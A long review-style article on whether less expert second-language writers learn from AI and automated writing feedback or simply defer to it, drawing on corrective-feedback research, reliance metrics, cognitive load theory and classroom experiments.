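# Do less expert writers learn from AI feedback or defer to it?

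## What it means to defer to feedback, and how that differs from learning

Corrective feedback is any response telling a language learner that something in their language is wrong. People writing in a second language (L2), meaning any language learned after the first, used to get it mainly from teachers marking essays, but much of it now comes from software. Chatbots such as ChatGPT can comment on a whole text within seconds, both for L2 writers and for first-language writers who doubt their own skill. Two bodies of research are relevant to how these writers use the comments. For decades, applied linguists have studied how learners respond to correction, and researchers in human-computer interaction study how people respond to automated advice on subjects from medical diagnoses to car prices.

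### Direct and indirect feedback

In *A typology of written corrective feedback types*, Ellis uses the example of a learner who writes "A dog stole bone from butcher." A teacher who gives direct feedback supplies the correct form, writing in the missing articles to make "A dog stole a bone from a butcher." A teacher who gives indirect feedback puts a cross before "bone" and before "butcher" to show that a word is missing, and the student has to find it. Some teachers add a clue, such as the code "art." for "article". Ellis puts such clues in a separate category, but Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production*, use a test that is easier to apply, which is whether the feedback contains the exact words of the edit. "Change 'eat' to 'ate'" does, so it is a direct correction, while "Change 'eat' to the past tense" is a hint.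 By that test "art." is indirect feedback, since the writer still has to produce the article.

Direct feedback requires very little thought, as Ellis points out, so it may fix the redraft without teaching the student anything. Indirect feedback requires more, but a cross marking the missing article before "bone" is no use to a student who has never understood articles. The type of error matters too. A learner who writes "put down the fire" can't work out from a general rule that English speakers put a fire out, whereas the past tense mostly follows rules that a hint can call to mind. Teachers seem to adjust for this. In an earlier study that Coyne and colleagues cite, they directly corrected 65.3% of the errors without a rule, compared with 36.7% of the errors with one.

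### Grammar checkers and chatbots

Automated writing evaluation (AWE) software, such as Grammarly and the Chinese system Pigai, marks writing or flags errors. Most AWE tools are older than chatbots. In *EFL teachers and feedback fatigue*, a lecture on teaching English as a foreign language, Hyland (2025) says they have mainly dealt with spelling, grammar and word choice. Even in these areas, they can cover less than a teacher does; in a case study of two Chinese students by Hyland and Victor Zhang, the teacher's feedback covered 16 types of error and Pigai's covered eight. Pigai highlighted errors and left the students to correct them, but Coyne and colleagues say AWE tools generally favour direct revisions, often with a click-to-fix button that a learner can press without considering the reason for the change.

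AI feedback, meaning comments or suggested edits from a large language model, also covers argument, organisation, evidence and tone. It is usually conversational. In a sample Hyland reproduces, ChatGPT responded to a learner's paragraph with warm praise, then listed the faulty phrases with a replacement for each ("on weekend" became "on the weekend" or "on weekends") and a friendly remark. This is direct feedback with some explanation, but Hyland found the explanations too vague to build knowledge of grammar.

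The way a chatbot presents its suggestions may matter as much as their content. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) observe in *Think Before You Accept* that commercial assistants typically return a long itemised list followed by a single question about whether to apply all of it. A writer can accept everything with one click, but accepting only some of the items requires a judgement and an action for each. Chatbots also comment on more than grammar checkers do, and so make different mistakes that a writer cannot catch by knowing grammar, such as inventing references or ignoring the conventions of the writer's field. The boundary between the two kinds of tool is blurring, though, because Grammarly and its competitors have added generative features, so a product's name no longer shows which kind of feedback its users received.

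### Better drafts, better decisions, better writers

Hyland asks whether AI can "really improve writers and not just texts". A third outcome, between improving the text and improving the writer, is how well the writer decides what to do with each suggestion. Researchers need a different measurement for each of the three.

Researchers measure improvement in a draft by counting its errors, or having raters score it, before and after feedback. Ellis describes a study by Dana Ferris of 146 essays by learners of English. Students eliminated 80.4% of the errors that teachers had marked, revised 9.9% incorrectly and left another 9.9% alone. Some of the eliminated errors disappeared because students deleted the passage. Ellis also repeats the linguist John Truscott's objection that a corrected second draft does not show whether the student can get the same thing right in a new piece of writing. A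 draft corrected with click-to-fix software is even weaker evidence of learning, because the student may not have typed the correction.

Many studies report uptake, which means changing the text in response to feedback, whether or not the change is right or the writer understands it. Uptake is often low. The opinion article *Stop perfecting the feedback, start supporting the uptake* (2026) cites a study of school pupils writing in their first language on a German feedback platform, in which 6,889 of 14,236 made no changes after receiving AI feedback. In another study it cites, high-school students took up 86% of AI feedback on surface matters such as grammar and 32% on meaning. These figures don't show whether the students weighed the feedback, since a student can accept or ignore every comment without judging any of them.

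To study writers' decisions about feedback, a researcher has to know which suggestions were worth accepting. The usual solution is to include some bad ones on purpose. Tao and colleagues gave each student eight suggestions on a draft, four of them deliberately flawed, and recorded which ones the student took.

Testing whether writers have learned from feedback requires having them write something new without help, ideally some weeks later and alongside a comparison group that had different feedback or none. *Stop perfecting the feedback, start supporting the uptake* gives one reason to expect that gains in the draft will not carry over to new writing. AI feedback systems offer solutions for the current text but no advice on how to write better in general. This is true of what they do by default, though a student can ask a chatbot for the general rule and will usually get it.

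### The four cases of reliance

A suggestion is either sound or flawed, and the writer either accepts it or rejects it. That gives four cases, which Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out for AI recommendations in general. Applied to writing, they look like this:

| | Sound suggestion | Flawed suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Writer accepts | Correct adherence: the draft improves | Wrong adherence: a new fault enters the draft |
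| Writer rejects | Wrong overriding: an old fault stays | Correct overriding: the draft escapes damage |

Over-reliance means accepting flawed advice, and under-reliance means rejecting sound advice. Discrimination combines the two into one figure, the rate at which a person accepts sound advice minus the rate at which they accept flawed advice.

Suppose a chatbot makes ten suggestions on an essay, of which eight are sound and two are flawed. Hanna accepts all ten. Yusuf checks each one and accepts only the eight sound ones. Pavel also accepts eight, but they include both flawed ones, and he rejects two that would have helped.

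| Writer | Acceptance rate | Sound accepted | Flawed accepted | Discrimination | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna | 100% | 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 0 points | 8 of 10 |
| Yusuf | 80% | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 100 points | 10 of 10 |
| Pavel | 80% | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | −25 points | 6 of 10 |

Yusuf and Pavel have the same acceptance rate, but Yusuf judged the advice perfectly and Pavel did worse than chance. When most of the advice is good, a writer with good judgement will accept most of it. Hanna showed no judgement, yet she made more right decisions than Pavel, and if the ten changes matter about equally, her essay will be better than it was.

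Schoeffer and colleagues show that this result is general. If a share *p* of the suggestions is sound, and a writer who can't tell which ones are sound accepts a share *A* of them, the expected share of right decisions is *A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*). With *p* at 80%, a writer who accepts half the suggestions at random decides correctly half the time, and one who accepts everything decides correctly 80% of the time. So as long as the tool is right more often than wrong, a writer who can't judge its suggestions does better by accepting more of them. The formula counts every mistake equally, although an invented reference can do much more harm to an essay than a missing "a" or "the".

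Writers defer when they accept a suggestion because of its source, without judging whether it is right. Automation bias is the related tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, even when the advice is wrong. Deference can be sensible for a weak writer with a good tool and a deadline. The worry is that writers who defer will learn less and will accept bad suggestions when the tool is wrong.

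Deference is also harder to observe than acceptance. A writer may accept a correction because it confirms what they already thought. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore want participants to answer both before and after seeing the advice, so that researchers can tell who changed their mind and who already agreed. Schoeffer and colleagues object that people may cling to their first answer, and that outside the laboratory many see the advice before forming one. A writer's draft is a kind of first answer, but it is ambiguous because an error like "stole bone" could be a slip that the writer would have caught on rereading or a gap in knowledge.

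Zero discrimination does not prove deference either, because a writer might study both flawed suggestions carefully and be fooled by both. Decision times and written reasons, both of which Tao and colleagues collected, help to distinguish deference from careful but mistaken judgment. Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute because they measure an attitude rather than the behaviour of relying on advice, and people can follow advice from a source they distrust.

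If a study measures only how often people accept advice, a change in the tool can look like an improvement in its users. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw the separate verdict from each source. By design, the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. These participants still followed the advice more often when the verdicts agreed, and they became no better at telling right advice from wrong.

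### Who counts as a less expert writer

Studies use "novice", "low-level" and "inexperienced" for at least four different things.

Low proficiency means low measured skill in the language, often on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2 (near-native). It limits a writer's ability to judge suggestions about grammar and phrasing, while little knowledge of the subject limits the ability to judge suggestions about content. Tao and colleagues planted flawed suggestions, including one that recommended a made-up or misapplied theory and another that misread what a statistical result would mean. A native speaker new to data analysis could accept both, while an experienced analyst with B1 English might reject both but accept a suggestion that uses the wrong preposition.

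People who lack confidence in their skill may be misjudging it. In a reasoning experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's (an odds ratio of 0.58), even after controlling for whether each answer was correct. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found the same pattern in a planning task, where the less people trusted their own planning, the more closely their final answers resembled the advice. Both results are correlations. Overconfidence can also lead to mistakes. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. So when *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes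 that novices over-rely on advice and experts under-rely on it, the difference could reflect skill, confidence or both.

Familiarity with the tool is also distinct from language proficiency. Hyland reports a study of seven Chinese students in which experience with digital tools considerably affected how they engaged with AWE feedback, regardless of their English proficiency. The sample is too small to settle much, but the finding is a reason not to infer proficiency from how someone handles software.

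General research on advice does not separate these traits. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance. Twenty of them used novices, mostly lay people or crowd workers, and so had few experts to compare them with.

The question can be tested in two parts, each of which needs writers who differ in one named trait. The first is whether less expert writers, given AI suggestions of known quality, distinguish less between them and accept flawed ones nearly as often as sound ones. The second is how well these writers do on a new text after a period of using AI feedback. If they have learned, they will write better than comparable writers who practised without it, but if they have become dependent, they will fall below the level they could have reached or kept without the tool.

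## What theories of language learning and advice-taking predict

Applied linguists have theories about what a learner must do with a correction to learn from it. Psychologists and engineers have theories about when people take advice, including from machines. Most of this work is older than chatbots, but it leads to definite predictions about how less expert writers will respond to AI feedback, and some of the theories conflict.

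### Five stages of processing a correction

In 1997 the linguist Susan Gass described five stages by which learners turn language they encounter into language they can use. Bitchener and Storch (2016), in *Written Corrective Feedback for L2 Development*, apply her stages to written corrections. For the learner who wrote "A dog stole bone from butcher", and whose teacher wrote in the missing articles, the stages would go roughly like this:

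- Noticing: the learner sees the added "a" and realises that it differs from what they wrote.
- Comprehension: they understand that English needs a word before "bone" here.
- Intake: they compare this with what they already believe. Perhaps they thought articles were optional, and now suspect that a singular noun for a countable thing needs one.
- Integration: they store the new idea in long-term memory, or strengthen an old one.
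- Output: they use it to write a correct sentence. If the sentence is still wrong, more feedback can start the process again.

After getting the sentence right once, the learner still has to retrieve the form and use it in new contexts over a longer period. Bitchener and Storch also describe the five stages as an idealised route, because a learner's memory, feelings or circumstances can interrupt it at any point.

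A click-to-fix button lets a writer go straight from noticing a suggestion to a corrected text, without having to work out what was wrong, compare the suggestion with their own idea of the rule, or remember anything. The software produces the output, which looks the same as a sentence from a learner who went through all five stages.

Some evidence suggests that writers think less about ready-made corrections. Liu and Yu (2022), in *L2 learners' engagement with automated feedback*, tracked the eye movements of 24 Chinese university students as they revised essays with Write & Improve, an automated writing evaluation tool from Cambridge. When the tool supplied a correction, the students looked at it for an average of 16 seconds and later reported making 0.91 attempts to work out the rule behind it. When it only flagged a word, they spent 22 seconds and made 1.57 attempts. When it shaded a weak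 sentence without saying what was wrong, they spent 40 seconds and made 2.21 attempts. Each kind of feedback addressed different errors, and a sentence takes longer to read than a word, so the form of the feedback may not account for the whole difference. One student was happy to see the flags disappear after accepting the corrections, but wondered about being able to correct such errors next time.

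Writers who are given a ready-made correction can still go through the middle stages, though. In *The comparative effect of direct written corrective feedback and metalinguistic explanation*, Shintani and Ellis summarise Jean Chandler's argument that direct feedback lets learners take in the correct form at once, whereas learners who guess from a hint don't find out whether they guessed right. This fits the stage model well, because a learner who is testing an idea about English needs an answer to test it against. A writer who stops to ask why the software added "a" may learn more than one who is only shown where the error is.

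Noticing more does not guarantee better writing, either. In *The Effects of AI-generated Reformulation Text as a Form of Feedback*, Guo (2024) gave half of 60 university students a ChatGPT rewrite of their own essay to compare with the original, while the other half corrected their essays themselves. Students with the rewrite noticed more features of the language, but their writing scores did not improve significantly more than the other students' scores. A study this small could have missed a modest benefit.

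### The case for prompting learners to repair their own errors

The best-known argument for withholding the answer comes from Lyster and Ranta's *Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake* (1997), a study of speech rather than writing. In one quoted exchange, a teacher was discussing formal letters with pupils learning in French, and a pupil mentioned "la chose en bas" (the thing at the bottom). The teacher repeated the phrase with an exclamation, and the pupil replied "la salutation finale" (the final closing). The pupil already knew the precise term but needed a push to produce it.

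Lyster and Ranta analysed 18.3 hours of lessons in four primary classes near Montreal where pupils studied ordinary subjects in French. Teachers most often responded to an error with a recast, in which they said the pupil's sentence back in correct form without remarking on the error. Prompts were rarer and included asking the pupil to complete or rephrase a sentence, giving a clue about grammar, asking what the pupil meant, and repeating the error.

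| Teacher's response | Times used | Pupils responded to it | Pupils repaired the error | Pupils repaired it without being given the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recast | 375 | 31% | 18% | 0% |
| Explicit correction | 50 | 50% | 36% | 0% |
| Elicitation | 94 | 100% | 46% | 46% |
| Grammar clue | 58 | 86% | 45% | 45% |
| Request for clarification | 73 | 88% | 27% | 27% |
| Repetition of the error | 36 | 78% | 31% | 31% |

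The zeros in the last column are true by definition, since pupils can't come up with an answer the teacher has just given them. The table also covers only the pupil's next turn, so it doesn't measure what pupils remembered. Lyster and Ranta call their claims about learning speculative, but offer two reasons to expect a benefit when pupils repair an error themselves. Pupils practise retrieving something they half know, which should make it quicker to retrieve later. They also have to work through the error using what they already know, which may lead them to revise their ideas about the language.

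Only some of this applies to writing software. One problem with recasts is that pupils may not recognise them as corrections, because teachers also repeat correct sentences. An edit marked on the screen is much harder to mistake for agreement. The argument about practice still applies, because a writer who accepts an edit does not have to recall the correct form. In *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, Šekrst and Kovačić (2026) observe that language models tend to reformulate a learner's sentence immediately, often without prompting the learner to repair it. They also warn that even a correct repair may be mechanical repetition.

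Comparisons between prompts and recasts remain controversial. Jaemyung Goo and Alison Mackey argued that the two are too different to compare and that the studies comparing them have design flaws. Lyster and Ranta defended the comparisons in a reply.

Lyster and Ranta also caution that prompting works only with learners who "already possess an adequate level of proficiency". One of their four teachers had pupils with much more experience of French. She used recasts for 39% of her corrections, against 60% to 68% for the others, and her pupils responded to 70% of her feedback, against 43% to 50% in the other classes. Lyster and Ranta think she could push her pupils harder because they knew more. But there was only one such class, so her teaching style could also explain the difference.

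### Truscott's argument that correction gives only superficial knowledge

John Truscott doubts that either prompts or answers do much good. When he called in 1996 for teachers to abandon grammar correction, he relied partly on experiments, whose meaning Dana Ferris and others disputed, and partly on a theory about two kinds of knowledge. Explicit knowledge is the rules a learner can apply with conscious effort, and implicit knowledge is what fluent speakers use without thinking. As Shintani and Ellis explain, Truscott accepts that correction can add to explicit knowledge, which helps in grammar tests and in revising a text that someone has already corrected. But he thinks it can't produce the "genuine knowledge of language" that people need to communicate. Learners seem to acquire some structures in a fairly fixed order, and a teacher can't know which ones a particular student is ready for.

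Truscott gave another reason in an interview with Mohebbi (2021), *25 years on, the written error correction debate continues*. He said that a great many things have to go right for a single correction to succeed, and that a failure in any of them can make it useless or harmful. For example, if a learner had an 80% chance of getting through each of the stage model's five stages, only about a third of corrections would get through all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Truscott granted that computers are good at keeping track of each learner's errors and don't get tired, but he was sceptical about how far this would help. On his theory, better software prevents failures caused by an inattentive teacher but not those that occur because the learner isn't ready.

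Other researchers accept the distinction between the two kinds of knowledge but think that one can lead to the other. Shintani and Ellis describe several versions of this view:

- Explicit knowledge may help learners notice a form when they meet it again in reading or conversation, so that implicit knowledge develops slowly. A single round of correction would then have no visible effect on it.
- Practice may turn explicit knowledge into a skill. This view favours feedback that makes learners correct their own errors, and gives them a reason to revise their drafts.
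- A correct form may feed implicit knowledge directly if it arrives while the learner is still trying to express something. Teachers' written corrections usually come too late for this. A suggestion that appears as the writer types comes closer, though researchers developed the idea for conversation.

Truscott's conclusion also matters less for writing than for speech, because writers have more time to recall a rule about articles and check the sentence. Shintani and Ellis therefore suggest that explicit knowledge may be enough to reduce errors in new writing, even if Truscott is right about implicit knowledge.

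Whether correction appears to work depends heavily on what students write in the test. In *The Effectiveness of Error Correction*, Truscott asks whether correction improves practical use, meaning writing or speech intended to express ideas or feelings rather than to practise grammar. He objects that many favourable studies corrected one simple grammar point in a special exercise, then tested students with the same exercise. A student who knows that the test is about articles will check them, but may still leave them out when writing an email to a landlord.

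### Why ready-made answers may suit beginners

The case for prompting depends on the effort of finding an answer being useful, but there is a strong argument that beginners waste much of that effort.

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, starts from the premise that people can keep only a few unfamiliar things in mind at once. A novice who tries to solve an algebra problem unaided uses most of that capacity searching for a step that works, and has little left for learning the general pattern. A worked example, which is a problem with its solution written out, removes the need to search. In experiments published in 1985, Sweller and Graham Cooper found that students who studied worked examples in algebra later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors than students who had spent the time solving problems themselves.

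This advantage fades as learners gain knowledge and sometimes reverses, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. Someone who already knows the pattern gains nothing from having each step explained, and has to spend effort fitting the explanation to what they know. Researchers have replicated the finding with many kinds of material since the mid-1990s. The reversal is most often partial, meaning that the teaching method makes a clear difference to novices or to experts but not to both.

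In L2 writing, the theory explains why a cross marking the missing article before "bone" doesn't help a beginner, while the correction "a bone" at least gives them a correct phrase to remember. An advanced learner who accidentally left out the article needs only the cross.

But a corrected phrase is an incomplete worked example, because a correction such as "a bone" gives the answer without the steps that an algebra example shows. The algebra students also studied their examples and then solved similar problems, whereas a writer who clicks "accept" may do neither. The theory better supports giving learners a correction with a clear explanation and then having them write a similar sentence. Chatbots can do this, though Hyland found ChatGPT's unprompted explanations too vague to teach much grammar. Lira and colleagues have since tested whether people can learn writing from AI-generated examples.

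The two camps disagree less than it first appears, since Lyster and Ranta don't recommend prompts for beginners and cognitive load theorists don't recommend worked examples for experts. They leave open how much a learner has to know before a hint becomes more useful than an answer. That threshold probably varies by error, since an advanced writer who has mastered articles may still be a novice with a phrase like "put out the fire". Coyne and colleagues chose between hints and answers by type of error and left the learner's level out of their system, because texts are easier to collect than facts about their writers.

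### When it makes sense for a novice to defer

Writers also have reasons unrelated to learning for accepting corrections, such as a job application due that night. Schoeffer and colleagues showed that if most of a tool's suggestions are sound, a writer who can't judge them does best by accepting them all. The same can be true of a writer who has some ability to judge them.

Suppose a tool makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are sound and 20 are flawed. Marta, who writes English at B1 level, judges 70% of the sound suggestions and 60% of the flawed ones to be right. Owen, an experienced editor, judges 95% of the sound ones and 10% of the flawed ones to be right.

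| | Sound suggestions doubted | Flawed suggestions doubted | Share of doubted suggestions that are sound | Right decisions using own judgement | Right decisions accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 24 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 75% | 64 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Owen | 4 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 18% | 94 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

When Marta doubts a suggestion, it is still 75% likely to be sound, so she does better to ignore her doubts, while Owen does better to act on his. If both do so, Marta will accept all 20 flawed suggestions and Owen will accept two. An experimenter who saw only those numbers might conclude that Marta was gullible, even though she made the best use of what she knew.

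This reasoning assumes Marta knows roughly how reliable the tool is, but a chatbot that is nearly always right about articles may be much less reliable about references. The best policy also changes when flawed suggestions do more harm than sound ones do good. If they do four times as much harm, a change is worth making only when it is more than 80% likely to be sound. Marta should then accept the suggestions that look right to her, of which 82% are sound, and check the others or leave them alone.

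Even a beginner is a better source than the tool on what they meant to say. Marta may not be able to tell whether a rewritten sentence is good English, but if she understands the new wording, she can often tell whether it makes her point.

Šekrst and Kovačić argue that a confident but false explanation of a rule leaves a learner worse off than no explanation, because its fluency makes the error hard to detect. Such explanations would make a larger share of flawed suggestions look right to Marta. Deferring is best for her current essay, but if she always ignores her doubts, she gives up practice that might improve her judgement.

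### Trust and self-confidence

The calculation for Marta depends on how reliable she and the tool really are. Her behaviour depends on how reliable she thinks they are.

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied when people rely on automation, using a simulated pasteurisation plant that operators could run by hand or leave to automatic controllers. They introduced faults and asked the operators how much they trusted the controllers and how confident they were in their own manual control. Operators generally used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and took over when the reverse was true. Some also had a standing preference for manual or automatic control.

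Two writers with the same skill can treat the same suggestion differently if one is more confident than the other. Suppose Aiko and Daniel both write at B1 level and rate their trust in a chatbot at 7 out of 10, but Aiko rates her own English at 4 and Daniel rates his at 9. When a suggestion looks wrong to them, Aiko will tend to accept it and Daniel to reject it. A highly skilled writer who has lost confidence may behave like Aiko. The reasoning experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* fits this pattern, since its more confident participants switched to the AI's answer less often.

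Writers' trust may be less accurate than plant operators' because the operators could see the results of their choices, while a writer who accepts a bad suggestion may never find out it was bad. Writers' trust may therefore depend on how fluent and assured the tool sounds. Trust may also affect how carefully people read suggestions. Liu and Yu cite a study by Jim Ranalli of six learners using Grammarly, who spent an average of between 11 and 19 seconds on each suggestion. Their times varied with how much they trusted the feedback and how valuable they thought it was.

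### Six predictions

These theories lead to six predictions, each of which evidence could contradict.

1. Writers accept ready-made corrections more often than hints, and process them less. This follows from the stage model, because a ready-made correction lets a writer change the text without comprehension, intake or integration. Lyster and Ranta's account of self-repair implies the same. The prediction would be wrong if writers who received corrections and hints on the same errors acted on them equally often, or if those given corrections thought about them just as much and could explain the changes just as well.

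2. Gains in the revised draft exceed gains in new texts. Truscott's theory and the stage model both imply this. It would be wrong if writers who had used AI feedback were as far ahead of a comparison group on a new-text test as they were on the revised draft. Confirming it tells us little, however, because even theorists who believe that correction works would expect some of the improvement not to carry over. A better test of Truscott's view is whether writers make any lasting gain in new texts where they are concentrating on what they want to say. His theory implies that they will gain little or nothing, while the idea that practice turns rules into skill allows for a real gain.

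3. Beginners often cannot use hints, so they need the form of feedback that asks least of them. Cognitive load theory yields this prediction, and Lyster and Ranta's condition about proficiency points the same way. It would fail if beginners could repair most of their errors from hints and then did at least as well on a new text as beginners who had received the answers. The expertise reversal effect adds that any advantage of answers over hints should shrink as proficiency rises. If answers helped advanced writers just as much as beginners, the theory would be wrong about writing even if beginners did need them.

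4. Novices accept more wrong advice than experts do. They have less knowledge with which to spot a flaw, and the example of Marta shows that accepting flawed suggestions can be a side effect of a sensible policy. To refute this, researchers would have to give the same flawed suggestions to writers of different skill and find that they accepted them equally often. The skill has to match the flaw, because proficiency in English offers little protection against a misread statistic.

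5. Novices gain more from right advice. This also follows from the theory of rational advice-taking, and partly from arithmetic. If a novice would get 50% of decisions right alone and an expert 90%, perfect advice that both accept adds 50 percentage points for the novice and only 10 for the expert. The result could still go the other way if novices failed to understand the advice or applied it badly, as the stage model allows. The prediction would be wrong if experts improved their drafts at least as much as novices did with the same sound suggestions. It concerns the quality of decisions and drafts, so a novice could gain a great deal in this sense and learn nothing.

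6. Deference follows trust minus self-confidence, not skill alone. This is Lee and Moray's finding applied to writing. Researchers could test it by raising some writers' confidence without changing their skill, for instance with encouraging feedback on an earlier task, and then offering everyone the same suggestions. If the more confident writers deferred just as much, or if skill predicted deference equally well among people with the same trust and self-confidence, the prediction would be wrong. It also limits prediction 4, because a beginner who greatly overestimates their English should reject many flawed suggestions, along with many sound ones.

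## Experiments on teachers' corrections

Long before chatbots, applied linguists had gathered evidence on two of these predictions: that corrections improve the marked draft more than later writing, and that beginners need answers rather than hints. Most of this evidence comes from a debate about whether teachers should correct grammar at all.

### Truscott's case and Ferris's reply

In the mid-1990s, nearly every teacher of L2 writing corrected grammar, and few had asked for proof that it helped. In *The Case Against Grammar Correction in L2 Writing Classes*, Truscott (1996) reviewed the experiments that had followed students through a course and found none in which students whose grammar was corrected ended up writing more accurately than others.

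Several of these experiments compared correction with comments on content. For ten weeks, Semke gave students of German comments on content, corrections, both, or marked errors to fix themselves. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, and the students who received only comments were the most fluent. After 12 weeks of Spanish classes, Kepner found no significant difference in accuracy between the half of the students who received corrections and the half who received comments on content. In Sheppard's experiment, the corrected students began to use fewer subordinate clauses, which Sheppard attributed to a fear of making mistakes. Truscott concluded that correction was useless, and also harmful because it took time from other work and discouraged students from attempting anything difficult.

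Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Robb, Ross and Shortreed gave four groups different amounts of information, from full corrections down to a count of the errors in each line, and found no significant differences between the groups at the end of the course. The study had no group without feedback, so Truscott treated the students who received only the counts as a no-feedback group. But those students also looked for errors as they rewrote their essays, so the result could equally mean that all four methods helped.

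Dana Ferris replied to Truscott in 1999. According to Meng's *Written Corrective Feedback*, Ferris argued that correction could help some students if it was "selective, prioritized, and clear", and that the existing studies were too few and too flawed to justify abandoning it. Many, for example, had no uncorrected group. In 2004 Ferris called for longer experiments that included one. Truscott thought the burden of proof was on those who wanted to correct, and Ferris thought it was on those who wanted to stop, but both needed experiments comparing corrected and uncorrected students.

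### Why revised drafts could not settle the dispute

Researchers had already shown that students can use corrections to fix a draft. Ashwell followed 50 Japanese college students through three drafts of an essay and found that they acted on about three quarters of the feedback on language. Ferris and Roberts underlined each error and coded it by type for one group of students, only underlined the errors for a second group, and left a third group's drafts unmarked. Both groups with marked errors revised better than the third, and the codes made no significant difference.

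The benefits in such studies are very large. Researchers usually report them as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If *d* is 0.5, the average corrected student does better than about 69% of the uncorrected students. In language research, a common guideline treats 0.4 as small, 0.7 as medium and 1.0 as large. Truscott lists three studies of revising or error-spotting with effects between 1.25 and 2.18. He accepts these results as evidence about revising but not about learning.

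Truscott and Hsu (2008), in *Error correction, revision, and learning*, tested whether students who revise successfully have learned anything. They asked 47 university students in Taiwan to write a story in class, based on eight pictures, and to rewrite it the following week. For a random half of the students, the teacher underlined errors in grammar and spelling on the first draft without saying what was wrong. The others revised unmarked drafts. The students with underlined errors reduced their errors significantly more. A week later everyone wrote a story about new pictures, without help, and the two groups made errors at virtually the same rate.

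So a better revision is not evidence of learning. But this experiment is also a weak test of whether correction ever teaches anything, because the students had only one round of underlining. Anthony Bruton pointed out that they made few errors in the first story, which left little room for improvement. He also objected that a single error rate for the whole text can hide learning, and he was right that students can make new kinds of errors in a new story. In the one set of stories that Truscott and Hsu printed in full, the student's errors with the past tense of "to be" fell by 75%, while the other errors in the new story were of kinds the teacher had not had a chance to mark. This is only one student, though, and some uncorrected students may have made similar progress.

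### Experiments on "a" and "the"

John Bitchener's solution was to study a single point of grammar. English speakers generally use "a" when they first mention something and "the" when they mention it again, as in "A dog stole a bone. The dog ran away." In an experiment published in 2008, he had 75 intermediate learners at two language schools in New Zealand describe a picture in writing, and measured how often they used the two articles correctly in this way. One group then received direct corrections, a second received corrections and a written explanation of the rule, a third received both plus a 30-minute lesson, and a fourth received no feedback.

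According to Meng, all three corrected groups used the articles more accurately than the fourth group in a new description soon afterwards, and again two months later. The students who had the lesson did best. Oddly, those given corrections and a written explanation did worse than those given corrections alone, but with only about 19 students in each group, the difference may be due to chance. Bitchener and Ute Knoch repeated the experiment with other learners. One version followed 52 students for ten months, and the improvement lasted the whole time.

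The effects in these studies are large enough to matter. Kao and Wible combined seven of them, most on these two articles, and found an average effect size of 0.76 on immediate tests and 0.80 on delayed ones. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that correction has no effect beyond the draft.

But Truscott's objection to testing students with the exercise they practised on applies to most of these studies. The rule about first and later mentions is only a small part of how English articles work, and a student who applies it too broadly may write "a sun" instead of "the sun" at first mention. Truscott notes that when Rod Ellis and colleagues used a more realistic test, the effect was close to 0.4. In the interview with Mohebbi, he also cites a 2021 replication by Ekiert and di Gennaro, who found that the narrow focus had made the treatment look much more successful than it was.

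### A large experiment on correcting everything

Van Beuningen, De Jong and Kuiken (2012) came closer to what Truscott had asked for. They studied 268 pupils at Dutch secondary schools, both native speakers of Dutch and L2 learners. The pupils wrote to convey information, in emails explaining a biology topic, such as honeybees, to a classmate. The researchers counted errors of all kinds.

The researchers assigned the pupils at random to four groups. A week after the first email, one group revised it using direct corrections, and another used codes that showed the type of each error. A third group revised it without help. The fourth wrote a new email instead, because Truscott had suggested that students might gain more from extra practice than from correction. All four groups wrote about new topics one week and four weeks later.

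Meng reports that pupils who had received feedback wrote more accurately than the others, both in the revised email and in the new ones. Only direct corrections led to lasting improvement in grammar, with a medium-sized effect. The codes worked better for other errors, such as spelling. Extra practice did not help more than correction, and the corrected pupils did not write simpler sentences, as Truscott had feared they would.

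This experiment is some of the best evidence that correction teaches, because it used random groups, a realistic task and many pupils. But the pupils received corrections on only one text, and four weeks is a short test of whether they remember them. Some pupils were also writing in their first language, so the average is not for L2 writers alone.

### A null result from Japan

Other researchers have corrected every error and found no evidence of learning. Karim and Nassaji (2018) gave 53 intermediate learners comprehensive feedback, which improved their revisions but had no significant effect on their new writing. McGrath (2021), in *The Effects of Written Corrective Feedback on Japanese EFL Students’ Writing*, also found no effect on new writing.

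McGrath paid 30 students at a Japanese university to write four short essays over two months, on what makes a good parent, student, friend and teacher. They had finished their English courses and were taking no others, so what they learned could not come from lessons. One group received corrections on the first two essays, a second received codes, and a third received nothing. All three had 15 minutes to revise each of these essays. McGrath then counted the errors per ten words in the first draft of every essay:

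| Group | First essay | Second essay | Third essay | Fourth essay, a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 1.25 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.28 |
| Error codes | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| Direct corrections | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 1.39 |

No group improved significantly. The students who received codes made fewer errors throughout than those who received no corrections, but they had also made fewer before receiving any feedback.

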